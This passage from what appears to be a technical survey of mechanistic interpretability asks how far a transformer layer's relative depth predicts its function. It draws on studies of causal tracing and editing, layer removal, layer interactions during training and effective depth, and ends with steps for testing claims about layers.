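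Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

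One reason may be that ROME works at almost any layer. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Across other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained less of the variation (58.5% on average), yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit used the same noisy input as causal tracing.

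Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing finds where a change in the weights can override it. Meng and colleagues had suggested that any middle MLP could store any fact. ROME's success at so many layers fits that idea but undermines the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit. Hochman and colleagues add that an edit may work because it changes a step the model needs, even if the fact isn't stored there.

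In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the strongest reply in favor of localization. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that location matters if the edit has to last. In two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, they found the MLPs that enrich the subject's representation and fine-tuned only those. For facts about athletes, these were the layers where a probe for the athlete's sport improved rapidly. The edits held up better when the questions were changed to multiple-choice, and the models were less likely to recover the old facts after retraining on half of them. An edit to the later extraction step may leave the old fact in the subject's representation, where a different prompt can still retrieve it.

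A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a seven-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The best edits to heads selected by a probe worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but so did the best edits to 16 random heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five were each enough on their own. Truthfulness is much broader than a single fact, such as who owns Beats Music, so facts could behave differently, but the result shows why such experiments should also edit random locations for comparison.

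The link between tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing results across groups of layers. Their rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. The −0.13 was instead measured across facts edited at the same layer. Tracing could therefore identify a good range of layers to edit for the average fact without showing which layer is best for a particular one.

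### How the roles develop during training

A component's role in recalling facts can also change as the model trains. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which attention heads and MLPs contributed to sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa" in each of 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. They called a component "general" if it contributed across the whole sentence and "answer-specific" if it contributed only to the answers of particular facts.

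The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 of 1,024, and answer-specific heads increased from 11 to 99. General heads stayed fairly consistent, but answer-specific heads changed often. Only about 20% of the heads that were answer-specific in either the last intermediate snapshot or the final model were answer-specific in both. That snapshot came less than a third of the way through training, so the heads had a long time to change. Heads in layers 10 to 18 switched roles less than those in earlier or later layers, and the MLPs were more stable than the heads.

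## Why a layer's position does not fix its function

Attention heads can switch roles as a model trains, and causal tracing can place the same fact at layer 12 or layer 20 depending on how the prompt is worded. Position still predicts a good deal about a layer's function, so labels such as "early" and "late" are useful. But relative depth works best as a first guess about what a layer does, and the guess can fail when the task, scoring method, architecture or training changes.

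### The case for position

Some of the best evidence for position comes from the linear maps that Csordás and colleagues fitted between two Qwen 2.5 models (section 1). One has 28 layers and the other 48, so there were 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps, one for each pair of layers. With s for a state in the shallow model, h for the state of the same token in the deep one, and M for the map, they measured

```
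error = |h − M·s| / |h|
```

Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the states at each layer of a deep model from the states at each layer of a model with 20 fewer layers. The errors were lowest between layers at about the same relative depth, which would pair layer 14 of the shallow model with about layer 24 of the deep one. If the deep model used its extra layers for something new, some of its states should have been hard to predict from any layer of the shallow model. The researchers conclude that the deep model does much the same computation in smaller steps.

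Some of this diagonal would appear anyway, because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the next token from the same vocabulary. Their first layers should therefore match, and so should their last. If the layers in between follow even a loosely similar order, the best matches form a line from corner to corner. The more informative result is that the line is roughly straight. The maps also compare residual streams, which hold what each model has accumulated by a given depth, rather than what attention or the MLP adds there.

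A second result covers more models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for the layer where a model's state best shows whether an answer is correct. They gave five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions followed by right and wrong answers, and recorded the state at the last token, scaled to length 1. From 50 questions they computed a direction:

```
d = average of ( state after the right answer − mean state after the wrong answers )
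```

To answer a new question, they chose the option whose state had the largest dot product with d. This picked the right answer to 66.5% of a set of science questions in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% when they ranked the options by the model's own probabilities. The best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way up the network in all five models, which have from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tested only seven depth settings, from 60% to 90%, and would have missed a better layer in the first half of a model. (The 56% comes from rounding in a model with 16 layers.) The choice of layer was also noisy. In Llama-3.2-1B, the selected layer gave an accuracy of 44.7%, but the layer at 75% depth gave 53.2%. Also, a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may not be one that the model uses (section 4).

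### The same layers on different tasks

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Only the first few layers mattered much when they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, but removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially when the models had to write out an answer. The questions were the same, so the scoring method alone changed which layers looked important.

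A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is "A", and removing a layer changes the logits like this:

| Next token | Intact model | One layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 6 | 5 |
| "B" | 3 | 3 |
| "Question" | 4 | 7 |

Without the layer, the model still ranks "A" above "B" among the listed answers, so the layer seems unnecessary. But when the model generates text freely, it starts a new question instead of answering the current one.

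Longer answers also give more chances for error. If removing a layer spoils each token with an independent probability of 1%, a one-token answer stays correct 99% of the time, but a 200-token solution does so only about 13% of the time. A large drop in accuracy on written answers therefore doesn't show that the removed layer does any reasoning, because the layer may just make a small contribution to every token.

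The task matters as well. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | How the model answers | Where removal hurts | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value that belongs to a key | Listed answers | First few layers | About 80 points |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | Listed answers | Early layers | About 30 points |
| MathQA (maths problems) | Listed answers | Early and middle layers | About 6 points |
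| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | Written solution | Unclear | 60 points or more |

The last row is unclear because Song and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They write in one passage that GSM8K depends on middle and deep layers in both Llama and Qwen, but in a later one that Llama depends on shallow and middle layers. The common claim that knowledge depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deep ones therefore has weaker support than the paper's abstract suggests.

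In Qwen3 8B, the layers that mattered for GSM8K were scattered through the model. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 was especially damaging, lowering the score by over 50 points in the worst cases. These layers are at about 17%, 64% and 97% of the depth of the 36-layer model. Within layer 35, removing certain single heads lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little effect, so describing the layer as a whole would hide the differences between its heads.

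Even when a property is easiest to read at the same depth on two tasks, it may not be the same property on both. Armstrong and colleagues computed separate correctness directions for science questions, biology questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. No two of these directions had a cosine above 0.31 in any model, and most were close to perpendicular. Choosing HellaSwag endings with the science direction was 11 to 27 points less accurate than choosing them with the model's own probabilities. Describing a layer as "the layer that represents correctness" is therefore too broad, even if the depth is right.

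### Gated attention and the middle phase

In the account from Section 4, models mix information early, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. Su (2026) found in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* that the compression phase can largely disappear when attention has a gate.

In standard attention, a head can add little by putting most of its weight on the first token, whose value vector is usually short (section 4). A gate provides a more direct way. With u for the heads' combined result just before the output matrix, and W_G for a learned matrix, gated attention computes

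```
gated u = u × sigmoid( Norm(h) · W_G )
```

one coordinate at a time. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, an input of −3 gives a gate of about 0.05, which shrinks a value of 4 to 0.19.

Su trained standard and gated models of about 450 million parameters on the same amount of text. In the standard model, the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variation fell sharply in the middle layers. The gated model had no clear dip, and its average attention to the first token was 0.9%, compared with 25.8% in the standard model. It also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 compared with 14.79, so compression in the middle layers doesn't seem necessary for a model of this size.

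Su hypothesizes that the gates filter out irrelevant context throughout the model, which would make a separate compression phase unnecessary. A simpler possibility is based on the dip in standard models, which comes mostly from one enormous vector at the first token (section 4). The gates may remove the reason for that vector and leave the processing of ordinary tokens mostly unchanged. Repeating the measurement without the first token in both models would help decide between the two explanations.

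Other designs changed the length of the last phase, refinement. Su gave every layer direct access to attention queries, keys and values computed near the bottom of the model. About two thirds of the layers in these models were in the refinement phase, compared with one third in the standard model. Su defines the start of the phase by a dip in the average similarity between tokens, which is a rather fragile marker. Still, a layer halfway up would count as "refining" in one design but not in the other, although the models have the same depth and width.

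### How training makes layers depend on each other

Training can change a layer's role even when the architecture stays the same. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much one layer's output depends on what an earlier layer has added. Write g_i(h) for everything that layer i adds to a stream h, and g_j for the same at a later layer j. The interaction between them is

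```
interaction = g_j( h + g_i(h) ) − g_j(h)
```

The first term is what layer j adds after layer i has run, and the second is what it would add if layer i had been skipped. If the two are equal, skipping layer i does not change what layer j adds. To compare models, Kim and Lim divide the length of the interaction by the length of the first term.

Suppose h is (1, 0) and layer i adds (0, 1). Layer j always adds 3 to the first coordinate of its input, and it adds four times the second coordinate's value to that coordinate.

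| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Layer j's output without layer i | (3, 0) |
| Layer j's output after layer i | (3, 4) |
| Interaction | (0, 4) |
| Relative interaction | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The independent part has a length of 3, or 0.6 on the same scale, so the 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the output depends on layer i. The ratio can also exceed 1. If layer i's contribution reduced layer j's output from (3, 0) to (1, 0), the interaction would be (−2, 0) and the ratio would be 2.

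The same idea extends to larger groups. For three layers, Kim and Lim take the result of running all three, subtract the results of running each pair, add back the results of running each layer alone, and subtract the original state. The remainder is the effect that depends on all three layers running together. The number of combinations doubles with each added layer, so a group of six has 64.

They tracked these values during the training of seven models, using groups of neighboring layers. The table shows four of them, including the models with the smallest and largest growth.

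| Model | Two layers, before and after | Growth | Six layers, before and after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.43, 0.69 | 1.62 times | 0.06, 1.38 | 23.6 times |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30, 0.54 | 1.80 times | 0.02, 1.40 | 64.4 times |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39, 0.80 | 2.05 times | 0.07, 1.08 | 16.5 times |
| Amber-7B | 0.30, 0.52 | 1.71 times | 0.03, 0.37 | 14.1 times |

Pairs of layers interact even in an untrained model, because anything layer i adds changes layer j's input. The "before" column is therefore needed as a baseline. For OLMo and Amber, this baseline may understate their growth because it comes from the earliest released snapshot, which had already had some training. The growth for six layers is so large partly because the starting values are tiny.

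The growth may occur because layer j learns to respond to what layer i computes, or because layer i starts to add longer vectors, which would change layer j's output more even if layer j responded in the same way. Kim and Lim acknowledge that their ratio doesn't correct for the size of the earlier layer's outputs.

To test whether the interactions matter, they subtracted each one from the stream just after the last layer in the group and, as a control, subtracted a random vector of the same length instead. Subtracting the interaction raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. In Amber-7B, the corresponding factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

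The control rules out length as the explanation, but it is fairly weak. This is because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the few directions that later layers rely on most, such as a constant normally present in the stream (section 6). Subtracting an interaction computed on a different text, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter test. It would remove much of the same constant, so any extra damage from subtracting the original interaction would have to come from removing information about the original text.

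### Two models with 32 layers

Kim and Lim also removed groups of layers. Two of their models, Pythia-6.9B and Amber-7B, allow an unusually direct test of position because both have 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. The table shows perplexity after they removed the same four layers from each model.

| Layers removed | Pythia-6.9B | Amber-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 11.0 |
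| 3–6 | 8,145.7 | 40.7 |
| 26–29 | 38.8 | 49.9 |

Layers 3 to 6 are indispensable in Pythia, but in Amber, removing them does slightly less harm than removing layers 26 to 29. Relative depth can't explain this difference, because these layers sit at the same relative depth in both models.

Massive activations might explain part of the gap. Some models create them in a single early layer and others in several steps (sections 2 and 4), so removing the same layers could prevent them in one model and leave them intact in another. Kim and Lim don't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, studying only Pythia would suggest that layers 3 to 6 are essential, which isn't true of Amber.

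### Tokens that settle at different depths

A layer's position can also be misleading within a single prompt. A lens can often predict function words from earlier layers than nouns and verbs (section 5), and the predictions for two tokens in one sentence can appear to settle six layers apart (section 6).

A broader measurement seems to be evidence against this. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M rotates each token's residual stream. The first and last layers rotated it by close to 90 degrees, and the middle layers by much smaller, fairly even amounts. Only about 0.4% of tokens stopped changing in the middle layers, and the ones Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents.

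Those exceptions are probably a side effect of massive activations, because a perpendicular output of length 10 rotates a residual stream vector of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees.

The state keeps changing for the other 99.6% of tokens, but a prediction can stop changing before the state does. Suppose a state of (1, 0) favors "Paris", whose readout direction is also (1, 0), over "London", whose direction is (0, 1). Rotating the state by 25 degrees changes it to about (0.91, 0.42), which still favors "Paris". The measurements are therefore compatible with predictions settling at different depths, but they give no evidence that the states of many ordinary tokens stop changing early.

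### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B. With e_l for the effect of skipping layer l on the computation at later tokens, they computed

```
depth score = ( sum over layers of  l · e_l ) / ( sum over layers of  e_l )
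```

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If layer 10 has an effect of 3, layer 30 has an effect of 1 and no other layer has any, the score is 15. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The tests used 20 examples at each level.

The architecture doesn't seem to prevent deeper processing. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps in a calculation used deeper layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not produce this pattern, and they suggest that fine-tuning may not be enough to change what a model learned in its original training. They inspected only a handful of problems, so these findings are tentative.

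Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same negative answer with 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family. They compared HellaSwag with GSM8K and with AIME24, a set of problems from a high-school maths contest. Effective depth here means the point where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction, and they located it in three ways:

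- where the cosine between a layer's output and the stream turns from negative to positive
- where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum
- where the lens's top five tokens start to overlap with the final top five by more than 30%

The table shows some of their results as a share of each model's depth.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
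|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Cosine | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | KL divergence | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Top-five overlap | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Cosine | 61% | 43% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | KL divergence | 75% | 7% | 89% |

For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the measure changes the answer by up to 38 percentage points, while changing the task changes it by at most 7. The 7% in the last row is almost certainly an artifact of the threshold. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. Their data rule out a large, consistent shift toward deeper layers on harder tasks, but noise could easily hide a shift of a few layers.

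In one comparison, models trained to reason at length in writing showed no difference in effective depth from their ordinary versions. The reasoning models probably do better because they process more tokens, not because they use more layers for each token.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, argue that averaging over long answers could hide an effect, because most tokens in the solution to a hard problem are easy to predict. If 5% of the tokens needed ten extra layers, the average would rise by only half a layer. They therefore used problems with one-token answers. Each is a short story about a family, and the model has to work out how two people are related. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Longer stories need up to ten such links.

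Researchers found limited evidence that pretrained models adapt to story length. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear in logit lens readouts several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

Accuracy may seem to start rising at a later layer for long stories partly because it is lower on them overall. Suppose accuracy on short stories is 0%, 8%, 40% and 80% at four consecutive layers, and accuracy on long stories is always a quarter of that. When short stories reach 8%, long stories reach only 2%, which is hard to notice with 100 examples per length. The rise for long stories would then seem to start a layer later, although both started at the same layer. This wouldn't easily explain a gap of several layers, but it is a reason to scale the curves to the same final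 height before comparing them.

Curth and colleagues also used patching, changing one relation in a story and then restoring the original state at a single token and layer. Information about the changed word generally moved to other tokens at an earlier layer in longer stories than in shorter ones. In stories about siblings only, it also reached the last token earlier, but this didn't hold in stories with more varied relations. So the models seem to spread the work over more layers partly by starting it earlier, which can't be detected by measuring only the layer where the work ends.

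Fine-tuning on the task made the effect clearer, and the fine-tuning method changed which layers did the work. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, family relations became readable at much earlier layers, and the models needed more layers to solve harder stories. These models lost their general language ability and did poorly on stories longer than those in training. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories, and answers appeared at about the same depth regardless of story length. In both cases, the models still spread the mixing of information over more layers for longer stories. A layer that joins word pieces in a general model may therefore be available for other work in a specialized one.

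The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Pretrained models show little sign of using many more layers for harder problems when they write out long answers, but some seem to use modestly more when they have to do the whole computation at a single token.

### Similar layers with different jobs

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for why extra layers bring so little that is new. They propose that many middle layers make similar attempts at the same transformation, and that the model benefits because their errors partly cancel. If ℓ layers each contribute an independent error of typical size σ, divided by ℓ, then

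```
typical total error ≈ σ / √ℓ
extra loss          ∝ (total error)²  ≈  σ² / ℓ
```

The second line holds because loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error. Doubling the number of layers should then halve the part of the loss that depends on depth.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. They used about 200 training runs of the Chinchilla models, which varied in width, depth and amount of data. The measured exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with the predicted value of 1. Under a rival account, in which each layer takes one small step along a smooth path, the exponent was about 3 in fully trained toy networks. Successive layers in real models also change the residual stream in largely unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. Liu and colleagues acknowledge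 that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

Layers can turn the residual stream by similar angles and still do different jobs, so the averaging account doesn't imply that the middle layers are interchangeable. In Pythia-410M, whose middle layers turn the stream fairly evenly, Kim and Lim found that removing layers 18 to 21 raised perplexity from 34.7 to 155.6, while removing layers 5 to 8 raised it to 15,978.

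Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups, each doing a different kind of work, and they found two such groups when they traced a fact through Pythia-12B. Under this account, a deeper model has more layers in each group, which would also explain why layers at the same relative depth match across two Qwen models. But the account gives no reason to expect the boundaries between groups to fall at the same depth in every model family.

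### How to test a claim about a layer

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a more careful claim in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, arguing that middle layers turn words into abstract rules. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern with different words. A probe trained on one vocabulary was best at recognizing patterns in the other when applied to the middle layers.

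They also scored attention heads by how strongly pairs of heads carry information that neither carries alone. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy on maths problems the most, and removing the lowest-scoring heads reduced it the least, with random heads in between. The general pattern appeared in five models from three families. When they scored MLPs alone, however, the scores no longer peaked distinctly in the middle layers but changed more gradually with depth.

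A researcher who wants to say what a layer does could follow these steps:

1. **Test several models.** Include at least two families and, if possible, two models with the same number of layers. Otherwise, a quirk of one family can look like a rule about depth.
2. **Use relative depth and scan every layer.** A search that starts at 60% can't find a peak at 40%, and colour maps of the middle blocks reveal nothing about the first or last one (section 3). Sampling every fifth layer can also miss a single important layer.
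3. **Record attention and MLP outputs separately.** Their contributions follow different profiles in different models (section 2). It also helps to name the token, since recalling a fact involves MLPs at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt (section 7).
4. **Add a control.** Depending on the method, compare the result with untrained weights (section 3), shuffled labels (section 4) or the removal of an equal number of random components.
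5. **Intervene on the task in question.** Replace the component's output with an average as well as with zero (section 6), and score the answers in the way the claim requires. A claim about written reasoning needs written solutions, not a ranking of listed options.
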